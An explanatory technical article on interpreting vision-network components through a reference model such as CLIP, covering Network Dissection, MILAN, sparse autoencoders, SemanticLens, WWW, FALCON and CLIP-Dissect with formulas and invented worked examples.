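# Using a Foundation Model as a Shared Semantic Space for Interpreting Other Neural Networks

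## What does it mean to explain one network through another?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Some interpretability methods use a second neural network, a large model already trained on images and their captions, which can score how well a phrase fits a picture. Researchers use these scores to describe in words the internal parts of the network they want to understand, called the *studied network*. The model that provides the scores is the *reference model*, usually CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, or one of its descendants.

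### Components without descriptions

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A neuron is the unit that computes one number in the list, and that number is its *activation* for the image. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations showing where its pattern appears. Researchers call this grid a channel, or often also a neuron. *Component* is the general word for any part that gets its own explanation.

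Engineers choose a network's layers, its training data and a measure of error, and training then adjusts all the weights together to reduce that error. Nobody decides in advance what each component should respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German institute that developed the SemanticLens system for labelling and searching components, contrasts neural networks with the Airbus A340-600, which has over four million parts whose functions engineers have to know and document. A neuron comes with no such documentation, so someone has to find its function after training. It may not have one that people can name, since Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which humans have no word.

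The oldest way to find out what a component does is to look at the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network, sorts them by the component's activation and studies the top few. If they all show bicycle wheels, the component is probably a wheel detector. Much early knowledge about networks came from this kind of inspection, including the discovery of edge detectors in the first layers of image classifiers and of neurons in text models that track quotation marks or the length of a line. But a person has to inspect every component. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is tiny by present standards, has 1,376 channels in its five convolutional layers, which would take about 23 hours to inspect at one minute each. If the network is retrained, the work has to be repeated, because the same position in a layer may not respond to the same thing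 after a new training run.

### Network Dissection and MILAN

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced visual inspection with a measurement. It treated each channel as if it were a tool for outlining things in images, and computed how well its outlines matched those of human annotators. For the human annotations, it merged five existing image collections into a dataset called Broden. Broden's labels, most of which apply to individual pixels, cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

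The procedure for a channel k starts by running all the Broden images through the network and finding the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's activations exceed. Each grid of activations is then enlarged to the size of its image, and the pixels above the threshold form a mask, M_k(x). The annotators' labels for a concept c form another mask, L_c(x). The score is the *intersection over union* of the two, summed over the dataset:

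IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Suppose the channel's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the "lamp" labels cover 1,400, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 2,000 pixels, so the score is 400/2,000, or 0.2. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept when the score exceeded 0.04, and labeled the channel with its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low, but they found that changing it did not affect which networks ranked as more interpretable.

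To test whether labelling single channels made sense, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. In that network, at least, the individual channels were more than arbitrary coordinates.

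Human raters checked the automatic labels against fifteen images per channel, with the most active regions highlighted. Among the channels that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers detect, and a channel that responds to something outside Broden gets a poor score or a wrong name.

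Lengthening the list takes a lot of work because, as *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) points out, every added concept needs its own pixel-labelled images. The paper also describes a 2020 version of Network Dissection that took its masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically. This version already explained one network through another, but the segmentation model itself needed pixel labels for training, and its categories became the new fixed list.

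*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) took a different way out. The paper introduced MILAN, which trains a captioning model to write a description for each neuron. Its developers drew 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and represented each by the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked. Three people per neuron then wrote down what the regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions to train on. For a new neuron with image set E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

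log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the captioner's probability for the description given the images, p(d) is its probability for any neuron whatever, and λ is 0.2. Subtracting the second part takes credit away from phrases so bland that they would suit everything. The result can be as specific as "splashes of water", for which Network Dissection has no good equivalent. On an AlexNet left out of the training data, MILAN's agreement with human descriptions was 0.38 on a text-similarity measure, against 0.24 for Network Dissection.

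MILAN still depends on what its annotators described. Its captioner sometimes made serious errors on visual concepts that were new to it, such as labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes. Extending it to medical images, for example, would require collecting more human descriptions.

### Components that respond to several things

Another of MILAN's errors comes partly from the neuron itself. The neuron responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but the description left out the cupcakes. This neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues' stricter definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation alter the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts. Polysemantic neurons are common. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they occur in the same layers as cleanly interpretable neurons, and their share grows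 with depth in the image classifier InceptionV1. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. A single simple label describes only part of what such a neuron does.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to pull the combinations apart. It is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, leaving the studied network unchanged. Write h for the layer's list of activations on some input. An encoder turns h into a longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original list from z. Training minimises, on average over many inputs,

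‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error forces z to preserve the information in h. The λ term penalizes the total size of z's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent* with its own learned direction in the layer's activation space. The decoder rebuilds h by adding the directions of the few active latents. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

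SAE latents can be much more focused than the original neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied SAEs to five layers of a CLIP image encoder and scored each unit by how closely the images that activate it resemble one another. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with one SAE design that had no more latents than the layer had neurons. When people were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they picked the higher-scoring set 79 per cent of the time. The layer scores are for the best unit in each layer, so we can infer little from them about a typical one. Barez and colleagues report that in a badly tuned SAE between 10 and 50 per cent of latents almost never activate, and that several latents may stand for the same concept.

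SAEs also make the labelling problem worse. The same experiments used up to 64 times as many latents as neurons. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, that is 65,536 latents, which would take more than a thousand hours to label at a minute each.

### Embeddings and CLIP

Labelling on this scale calls for a way to match pictures with arbitrary phrases that does not need a person each time. Models like CLIP do it by turning both into vectors, that is, ordered lists of numbers, in one common space. The vector that a model assigns to an input is its *embedding*. A real embedding has hundreds of entries, and a single entry need not mean anything. The useful information lies in the direction of the whole vector, so the standard measure of likeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y:

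cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

In an invented example with three-entry embeddings, a photograph of a dog has the vector (3, 4, 0), the phrase "a dog" has (4, 3, 0) and the phrase "a lorry" has (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The dot product of the photograph and "a dog" is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 25, gives 0.96. The same calculation for the photograph and "a lorry" gives (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48, so "a dog" is the better description. Doubling every entry in the photograph's vector would change neither score.

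CLIP's embeddings come from two networks, one for images and one for text, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Training goes through the pairs in batches of N = 32,768. For each batch the system computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. N of these values belong to real pairs, and the other N² − N, over a billion of them, belong to wrong ones. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

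−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The fraction is the right caption's share of the total weight across all captions in the batch, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. A second loss does the same for each caption against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. This draws matching images and captions together and pushes the others apart. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. It starts at 0.07 and changes during training. At 0.07, a caption whose similarity is higher by 0.1 gets about four times the weight.

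To classify a photograph with CLIP, one embeds a phrase for each possible answer and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's, so no fixed list of categories is needed. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that classifier was trained on.

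*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two completely separate regions of their shared space. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with CLIP's loss on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and found an average similarity of only 0.34 between an image and its own caption. The loss allows such a low value because it depends only on how the right caption's similarity compares with that of the other captions. CLIP still usually matches images with the right captions. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) had it match images and captions in batches of 256 pairs, and its top choice was correct 97 per cent of the time on web data from the LAION collection and 71 per cent on COCO.

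A similarity score between a picture and a phrase becomes informative when it is compared with the scores of other phrases for the same picture. A score of 0.3 does not mean that the phrase is 30 per cent likely to be right. Texts and images should not be ranked together either, because when Grassucci and colleagues searched a CLIP-trained space with a text query, the nearest results were all texts.

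### The reference model as labeller

Suppose the images that most strongly activate a component are all photographs of dogs in snow. Network Dissection would need annotators' outlines of dogs and of snow, and MILAN would need a captioner trained on human descriptions of similar neurons. CLIP needs only the photographs and some candidate phrases, because it learned from captions that people had already put on the internet. Oikarinen and Weng also stress that the images and the words no longer have to come from the same dataset. Researchers can run any collection of images through the studied network (the *probing dataset*) and draw labels from any list of words or phrases (the *concept set*).

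The reference model also gives separately trained networks a common vocabulary. Channel 40 in one classifier has no connection with channel 40 in another, and the two layers may differ in size. Once the components of both networks are embedded in the reference model's space, researchers can compare them or search them with the same phrase. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference model a "semantic expert" for this reason.

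This method explains one opaque network through another, and it is partly fair to object to that. But the method only needs CLIP to rank phrases for pictures about as a person would, which people can check by looking at the pictures, without understanding CLIP's internals. Where CLIP ranks badly, the explanations will be bad too, and they inherit CLIP's biases along with its vocabulary. Whatever the reference model, a label describes only what activates a component. Finding out whether the studied network uses that component to reach its decisions takes further evidence, such as changing the activation and observing the output.

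Researchers connect a studied network to a reference model in three ways. SemanticLens uses the reference model to embed a component's *concept examples*, the images or image crops that activate it most. CLIP-Dissect matches the component's activations across the probing dataset with the reference model's scores for each phrase. Text-to-Concept learns a *translator*, a map from the studied network's whole representation to the reference model's space.

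## How is a single component placed in the reference model's space?

A channel in an image classifier outputs a grid of numbers, which the reference model, CLIP, can't embed because it accepts only images and text. SemanticLens instead collects the image regions that activate the channel most, embeds them with CLIP and averages the results. This average is the component's *semantic embedding*, which researchers can compare with the embedding of a phrase, a picture or another component.

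### Choosing the examples

SemanticLens runs every image x of the probing dataset D through the studied network and records the activation of component k. If the component outputs a grid, the system averages the grid into one number, M_k(x). It then keeps top_m(M_k, D), the m images with the highest values, where m is 30 by default.

Averaging the grid favours patterns that fill much of the image. If a four-cell grid reads 4, 4, 4, 4 for one photograph and 10, 0, 0, 0 for another, the first ranks higher by average and the second by maximum. Dreyer and colleagues tried both rankings and found that averages worked slightly better for labelling. They also preferred real images to synthetic ones optimised to activate the component, because synthetic images often look unlike anything in the training data.

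In the ImageNet experiments, the semantic embedding had settled by 30 examples, though some analyses used 50. For ResNets, a common family of convolutional classifiers, the labels stopped improving at about 20 examples. For the older VGG networks, more examples sometimes made the labels worse, perhaps because a VGG neuron's top images have less in common.

Every component gets its 30 images, even if it barely activates or the probing dataset doesn't contain what it responds to, and neither problem can be detected from the ranking alone.

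### Cropping to the part that matters

A photograph usually contains a lot that is unrelated to the component. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of two neurons, one for noses and one for eyes. Both respond to photographs of faces, so their top images may be nearly the same, and embedding whole photographs would give them nearly the same vector. Embedding crops of the noses and eyes instead would give them distinct vectors.

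SemanticLens finds the crop with *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP), a method that traces a component's activation back to the pixels behind it. CRP extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a quantity of "relevance" at the network's output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron i has activation a_i and feeds neuron j through the weight w_ij, it receives

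R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj ] R_j

where h runs over all the neurons that feed j. For example, if a neuron with relevance 10 received an input of 4 from one neuron and 1 from another, the first gets 8 units of relevance and the second gets 2. When the process reaches the image, the relevance of the pixels forms a heatmap.

For cropping, CRP starts at the component instead of the output. It assigns all the relevance to the channel's most active grid cell and works back from there. SemanticLens uses a variant of the rule that counts only positive contributions in convolutional layers, so the heatmap shows only what raised the activation.

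The system then blurs the heatmap with a filter 51 pixels wide, nearly a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image, and crops the photograph so as to keep every pixel above 1 per cent of the heatmap's peak. This is a generous limit, and the crop usually keeps some of the surroundings. When Dreyer and colleagues show crops to people, they also darken the pixels below 2 per cent. They leave out the darkening when they embed a crop, because the reference model may have seen few such images in training. With CRP(x) for the cropped image, the component's set of concept examples is

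E_k = { CRP(x) : x ∈ top_m(M_k, D) }

A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and represents each tile by a list of numbers, called a token. CRP was not available for these networks when Dreyer and colleagues built SemanticLens, so they took the component's value at each token, arranged the values in a grid, and enlarged the grid to the size of the image to make a heatmap. This heatmap is a rougher guide than CRP because it shows only where the component is active. A transformer moves information between tiles, so the pixels that caused the activation may be somewhere else.

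The official SemanticLens library lets users change both choices: they can use uncropped top images, and they can rank examples by relevance (how much the component contributed to an output) instead of by activation.

### Averaging the crops

Let F(x) be the vector that the reference model's image encoder assigns to a crop. The semantic embedding of component k is

ϑ_k = (1/|E_k|) Σ_{x ∈ E_k} F(x)

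where |E_k| is the number of crops. For networks trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues mostly used Mobile-CLIP, a compact relative of CLIP. For a network that diagnoses skin lesions they used WhyLesionCLIP, which learned from images of such lesions. An encoder without a text side, such as DINOv2, also works for comparing components with each other, but it cannot score phrases.

Averaging is meant to cancel whatever differs from crop to crop. Suppose the space has three dimensions, where the first is high for dogs, the second is high for lorries, and the third is positive outdoors and negative indoors. The phrase "dog" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "lorry" has (0, 1, 0). Component A has four crops, two of dogs outdoors at (4, 0, 3) and two of dogs indoors at (4, 0, −3). Each crop's vector has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 4/5, or 0.8, with "dog". The outdoor and indoor values cancel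 in the average, which is (4, 0, 0) and has a similarity of 1 with "dog".

The settings cancel out in the average only because they vary. If all four dogs were outdoors, the average would be (4, 0, 3), and the phrase "dog outdoors" at (1, 0, 1) would score 0.99 against 0.8 for plain "dog", even if the component did not respond to the setting. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons but may get the label "cat" because cats often sit in the cartons. Cropping helps little when the cat is inside the carton, so the paper compares the top images with similar images that do not activate the neuron.

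Polysemantic components cause a different kind of error. Component B has two crops of dogs, at (4, 0, 3) and (4, 0, −3), and two of lorries, at (0, 4, 3) and (0, 4, −3). Their average is (2, 2, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.71 with "dog" and the same with "lorry". Now add the phrase "toy" to the concept set, at (2, 2, 1), because toys come in both shapes. Its similarity with the average is

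(2·2 + 2·2 + 0·1) / (√8 · 3) = 8/8.49 ≈ 0.94

SemanticLens would label the component "toy", though none of the four crops shows one. In a real space with hundreds of entries, there may be no phrase that falls between the themes like this, and 0.71 may be the highest score in the concept set. The component would then be named after only one of its themes. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj et al., 2023) shows a real component of this kind in DINO, an image model trained without labels. The component's top images include both mushrooms and water towers.

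A short average is a warning that the crops' vectors point in different directions and partly cancel. Every crop's vector has length 5, but A's average has length 4 and B's has length 2.83. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so Dreyer and colleagues use the individual crops to compute separate scores for how clear or polysemantic a component is.

### Searching and labelling

Searching and labelling use the same score. A search ranks the components against a fixed query, which can be a phrase or a set of example images. Labelling ranks the phrases against a fixed component.

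For text, SemanticLens puts each concept into several templates and averages the embeddings. For "wheel", the default templates give "wheel", "a wheel", "wheel-like" and "an image of a close up of wheel". Part of the resulting vector reflects the wording of the templates, so the system also embeds the templates with the concept left out. This is the *null embedding*, written e here. The score of component k for a phrase with embedding t is

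a_k(t) = cos(ϑ_k, t) − cos(ϑ_k, e)

A search for t returns the components with the highest a_k(t). Labelling gives component k the phrase with the highest a_k(t), or no label if that score is below a threshold. The number of unlabelled components therefore depends partly on the threshold, which Dreyer and colleagues set to 0, 0.01 or 0.025 in different analyses.

The subtraction affects less than one might expect. For two phrases t and u and a single component k,

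a_k(t) − a_k(u) = cos(ϑ_k, t) − cos(ϑ_k, u)

The null term is the same for both phrases and cancels, so it can never change which label comes first. For two components j and k and a single query t, it does not cancel:

a_j(t) − a_k(t) = [cos(ϑ_j, t) − cos(ϑ_k, t)] − [cos(ϑ_j, e) − cos(ϑ_k, e)]

If component j resembles the empty prompt much more than k does, the subtraction can rank j below k even when j is closer to t. The subtraction also affects the threshold. The condition a_k(t) ≥ δ is equivalent to cos(ϑ_k, t) ≥ δ + cos(ϑ_k, e), so each component has its own minimum cosine similarity to t.

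Here is an invented case with two components:

| | Similarity with "wheel" | Similarity with the empty prompt | Score for "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Component 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

A search for "wheel" by raw similarity would return component 2 first, while the corrected search returns component 1 first. With a threshold of 0.025, component 1 gets the label "wheel" and component 2 gets no label. But if "tyre" has a raw similarity of 0.26 with component 2, it ranks below "wheel" for that component with or without the correction.

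Dreyer and colleagues credit the subtraction with more faithful labels. Algebraically, it cannot give any component a better label, so it can only have helped by excluding weak ones. The templates are a more likely cause of any improvement in the choice of label, since they change the phrase vectors. Labels did improve in an experiment that compared phrases with and without a template.

### The modality gap

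The scores in the invented table are close together because real scores are too. The *modality gap*, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings, also affects real scores. A semantic embedding is an average of image vectors, so it lies on the image side of the gap, while every phrase lies on the text side.

To see what this does to a score, scale the component's embedding and the phrase's embedding to length 1 and call them v and t. Let m_I be the average of the component vectors and m_T the average of the phrase vectors, and write v = m_I + v′ and t = m_T + t′. The cosine similarity is then

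v · t = m_I · m_T + v′ · m_T + m_I · t′ + v′ · t′

The term m_I · m_T is the same for every pair and sets the general level of the scores. The term v′ · m_T depends only on the component, and m_I · t′ depends only on the phrase. Only v′ · t′ reflects how well a particular phrase fits a particular component, and it may be a small part of the total. This is why a raw similarity of 0.3 is hard to interpret and a threshold as small as 0.025 can be useful. An image query will also tend to score higher than a text query for the same idea, because it is on the same side of the gap as the components.

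Subtracting the null embedding removes the first two terms, because the empty prompt is also a text and shares them, but it leaves the phrase's own bonus, m_I · t′. If "object" lies nearer to the image side than "spoon" does, it has an advantage on every component in the network. Suppose that for one component v′ · t′ is 0.06 for "spoon" and 0.04 for "object", but "object" has a bonus of 0.03 and "spoon" has none. "Object" then scores 0.07 and "spoon" 0.06, and no choice of null embedding changes which is higher.

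*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) deals with the gap by *mean-centring*, which subtracts the average image embedding from the image vectors and the average concept embedding from the concept vectors before comparing them. In the example, this would leave 0.06 against 0.04, and "spoon" would score higher. Mean-centring can therefore correct the choice of label, which the null embedding cannot. However, the result then depends on which images and phrases were averaged. The SemanticLens formulas do not include this step.

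### WWW and FALCON

Two earlier systems also start from a component's top images and compare them with text in CLIP's space. The first, *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024), explains the "what, where and why" of a network's decisions, and its "what" part labels neurons. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, it measures the image's similarity to every phrase and subtracts the image's similarity to a bare template such as "a photo of". It then averages these differences over the images for each phrase.

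So WWW averages scores, whereas SemanticLens averages vectors. Dreyer and colleagues argue that averaging the vectors first reduces noise. For labelling, however, the order makes no difference if the image vectors have length 1. Let r be the average of those vectors, and let t and e be the phrase and the bare template, also at length 1. Then

WWW score = r · (t − e)

SemanticLens score = r · (t − e) / ‖r‖

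For any one component, ‖r‖ is a fixed positive number, so both methods rank the phrases in the same order. Their results can differ when a search compares several components. Without a template term, the query "dog" gives components A and B from the earlier example scores of 1 and 0.71 under SemanticLens, but 0.8 and 0.4 under WWW's formula. Averaging the scores penalises a component whose examples differ from one another.

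WWW also uses a different threshold. It keeps every phrase whose score exceeds a fraction α of the neuron's best score, so a neuron can have several labels. Here the template does affect the outcome, because subtracting its similarity lowers every score by the same amount but lowers the cut-off by only α times that amount. Suppose two phrases have raw average similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, and α is 0.9. Without the template, the cut-off is 0.27 and both phrases are kept. If the template's similarity is 0.20, the scores become 0.10 and 0.08, the cut-off is 0.09, and only the first phrase is kept.

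Allowing several labels suits polysemantic components but does not fully solve the problem they pose. For component B, WWW's formula gives "toy" a score of 0.53 and "dog" and "lorry" 0.40 each. With α at 0.7, component B would get all three labels, and the wrong one, "toy", would still rank first. Ahn and colleagues use whole images to find these major concepts and repeat the procedure with crops to find minor ones, while SemanticLens uses crops throughout.

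The second system is FALCON, by Kalibhat and colleagues. It has no ready-made concept set and takes its words from captions. FALCON selects every image whose activation exceeds a threshold and crops it with GradCAM, a heatmap method based on gradients. CLIP then compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million image–text pairs, and FALCON keeps the five best captions per crop. From these it extracts nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. If T is the set of crops, the score of a word w is

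Word Score(w) = (1/|T|) Σ_{q ∈ T} max_p C_{q,p}(w)

where C_{q,p}(w) is the similarity between crop q and its p-th caption if that caption contains w, and zero if it does not. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08. With caption similarities around 0.3, a word would have to turn up for a little over a quarter of the crops.

Many of the surviving words are true of the images but too general. FALCON therefore looks for images that resemble the top images according to the studied network's other features but activate this one less than average. It extracts words from these images in the same way and deletes them from the component's list. For a feature that responds to komondors, a breed of dog with a white, mop-like coat, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Bouanani and colleagues object that a deleted word may have been partly right.

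FALCON also leaves many components unexplained. Kalibhat and colleagues explained a feature only if more than ten images exceeded the activation threshold, and only about 20 per cent of features met this requirement. To cover more of the network, they also explained groups of features, because the images that activate two features at once often have more in common than the top images of either. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron labels, applied the original FALCON to a ResNet-18 and found that it worked only for layers 2 to 4.

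| | SemanticLens | WWW | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 30 with the highest activation | a set with high activation | all above a threshold, and more than ten |
| Region | crop from CRP | whole image, then crops for minor concepts | crop from GradCAM |
| Source of words | a concept set | a concept set | web captions |
| Averages | image vectors | similarity scores | word scores |
| Result | one vector, and at most one label | one or more labels | a list of words |

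The last row most affects what researchers can do afterwards. WWW and FALCON describe components only in words, which makes comparisons crude because synonyms such as "lorry" and "truck" do not match. SemanticLens gives each component a vector, so researchers can compare components directly and answer new queries without going back to the images.

### What the top examples leave out

All three systems treat the inputs that activate a component most strongly as defining what it does. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not always hold. Components that violate it are easy to construct.

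A channel might respond to red things, and most strongly to fire engines. Suppose that in a probing dataset of 10,000 images, 30 fire engines produce activations averaging 9.5, 600 other red objects produce about 5 each, and the rest produce almost no activation. SemanticLens takes the 30 fire engines and labels the channel "fire engine". But fire engines account for under 5 per cent of the images that activate the channel and under 9 per cent of its total activation. The weaker activations also affect the network's computation. If the next layer multiplies this channel by 2, a fire engine adds about 19 to the sum and a red scarf adds about 10. The label describes what activates the channel most strongly, but it is too narrow for everything the channel responds to. A researcher who searched the network for "red" might miss the channel.

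Negative activations can be as informative as positive ones. Many convolutional networks set negative values to zero before passing them on, so those values have no effect on later layers. In the vision transformers that Dreyer and colleagues studied, the last layer receives negative values unchanged. If a component outputs 8 for snow and −8 for sand, and the weight from it to the class "camel" is −2, then sand adds 16 to the score for "camel", but the component's top images show only snow. Dreyer and colleagues therefore treat each such component as two, one described by its highest activations and the other by its lowest. This doubles the number of components and still leaves out intermediate activations.

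*What is Missing?* (2026) examines how a component can also respond to the absence of something. Suppose a component outputs g − 2c, or zero if that is negative, where g is the amount of grass in an image and c is 1 if there is a cow and 0 if not. An empty meadow with g = 1 gives an output of 1, and adding a cow reduces it to 0. The top images are all empty meadows, so the component will be labeled "meadow". No crop can show the absent cow, so the label omits the fact that a cow suppresses the output. FALCON's comparison images don't solve this problem. FALCON looks for similar images that don't activate the component, which here are meadows with cows. It would extract "meadow", "grass" and "cow" from them and delete all three from the component's list.

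## How can a component's activations be matched to named concepts?

SemanticLens labels a component by giving it a vector in the reference model's space. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead uses CLIP to score every probing image against every phrase, then gives the component the phrase whose scores across the images best track its activations.

### CLIP-Dissect

The first step computes a table P with one row per probing image and one column per concept. If I_i is CLIP's embedding of image i and T_m its embedding of concept m, the entry is

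P_im = I_i · T_m

Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words as concepts. The table depends only on the images, the words and CLIP, so it can be reused for every component of every network.

The second step runs the images through the studied network and records one number per image for component k. If the component outputs a grid, CLIP-Dissect averages it. The result is the activation vector q_k, which has as many entries as P has rows. The third step compares q_k with each column of P and picks the concept with the highest similarity:

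label of k = argmax_m sim(t_m, q_k; P)

The choice of the function sim has a large effect on the labels. Here is an invented case with four images and three concepts, for a component that detects zebras:

| Image | Activation | "zebra" | "safari" | "photo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on a plain | 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Zebra by a river | 3 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Brown horse | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
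| Striped shirt | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

### Why cosine similarity does poorly

The obvious candidate for sim is the cosine similarity between the activation vector and a column. For "zebra" it is

(4 · 0.30 + 3 · 0.28) / (5 · 0.507) ≈ 0.81

"Safari" gets 0.90 and "photo" 0.70, so the component would be labeled a safari detector, even though CLIP scores "zebra" above "safari" on all four images.

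On the two zebra photographs alone, both columns match the activations almost perfectly. The difference comes from the horse and the shirt, which don't activate the component but still get moderate "zebra" scores because one is shaped like a zebra and the other has stripes. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity did poorly in their tests for the same reason, because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the component. Those images usually make up most of a real probing dataset.

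Cosine similarity also depends on the component's average activation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, added 1 to every activation of the neurons in a bird classifier, and cosine similarity could then barely pick out the right concepts. The added constant has no functional importance because the next layer can absorb it. In the zebra example, adding 30 to all four activations would make "photo" the winner.

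Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's average before comparing them. But like cosine similarity, it rescales every column separately, so it can't use the fact that "zebra" outscores "safari" everywhere. Oikarinen and Weng also tried a function called *rank reorder*, which checks whether a concept puts the images in the same order as the activations do. Here "zebra" and "safari" both match that order perfectly, so they tie.

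CLIP's raw scores are part of the problem because they stay well above zero for concepts absent from an image. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced these scores with human labels or estimated probabilities, correlation and cosine similarity performed best of the 18 measures they compared.

### What WPMI and SoftWPMI reward

*Weighted pointwise mutual information* (WPMI) has the same form as MILAN's score for descriptions, but it needs no trained captioner. It starts by making the concepts compete for each image:

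p(t_m | x_i) = exp(a P_im) / Σ_n exp(a P_in)

The constant a controls how much a small lead counts. Let B_k be the set of images that activate component k most. The score is

wpmi(t_m, k) = Σ_{x_i ∈ B_k} log p(t_m | x_i) − λ log p(t_m)

The sum is the log of the probability that every image in B_k shows the concept, treating the images as independent. It is high when the concept fits all of the top images, and it doesn't use the rest of the dataset. The second term, λ log p(t_m), is MILAN's penalty for generic descriptions. CLIP-Dissect estimates p(t_m) by averaging the probability from the first term over all components in the layer.

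In the example, let B_k be the two zebra photographs, let a be 10, and suppose that the layer has one other component, whose top images are the horse and the shirt. "Zebra" has probabilities of 0.377 and 0.345 on the two zebra photographs. Their product is 0.130, with a log of −2.040. The product for the other component is 0.060, so the average is 0.095, with a log of −2.355. With λ at 0.6, the score is −2.040 + 0.6 · 2.355 = −0.627. The same calculation for the other concepts and other values of λ gives:

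| Similarity function | "zebra" | "safari" | "photo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| WPMI, λ = 0 | −2.04 | −3.24 | −1.64 |
| WPMI, λ = 0.6 | −0.63 | −0.99 | −0.95 |
| WPMI, λ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | −0.49 |

"Photo" scores highest without the penalty because it fits everything, while "safari" scores highest with the full penalty because it fits the other component's images so badly. "Zebra" scores highest when λ is between about 0.33 and 0.86. Oikarinen and Weng used 0.6 for WPMI, with 28 images in B_k, because these settings gave the best labels for the output neurons of one ResNet-50. Other layers and networks may need different values.

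Unlike the null embedding in SemanticLens, the penalty can correct for a word that scores higher than others on every image simply because of where it lies in CLIP's space. Such a word raises both the sum and the penalty, so at λ = 1 its advantage largely cancels. But the penalty also makes a component's label depend on the other components in its layer. If every component in a layer responded to dogs equally well, "dog" would score zero for each of them at λ = 1, and a less accurate word could win.

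WPMI also needs a fixed size for B_k, though some components respond to many more images than others. *SoftWPMI* replaces membership of the set with a probability b_i that image i belongs to it. An image that belongs contributes the factor p(t_m | x_i), and one that doesn't contributes 1, so the expected factor is a mixture of the two. The sum becomes

Σ_i log [ 1 − b_i + b_i p(t_m | x_i) ]

and the penalty changes in the same way. Oikarinen and Weng let b_i fall in a straight line from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th, and set it to zero for all others.

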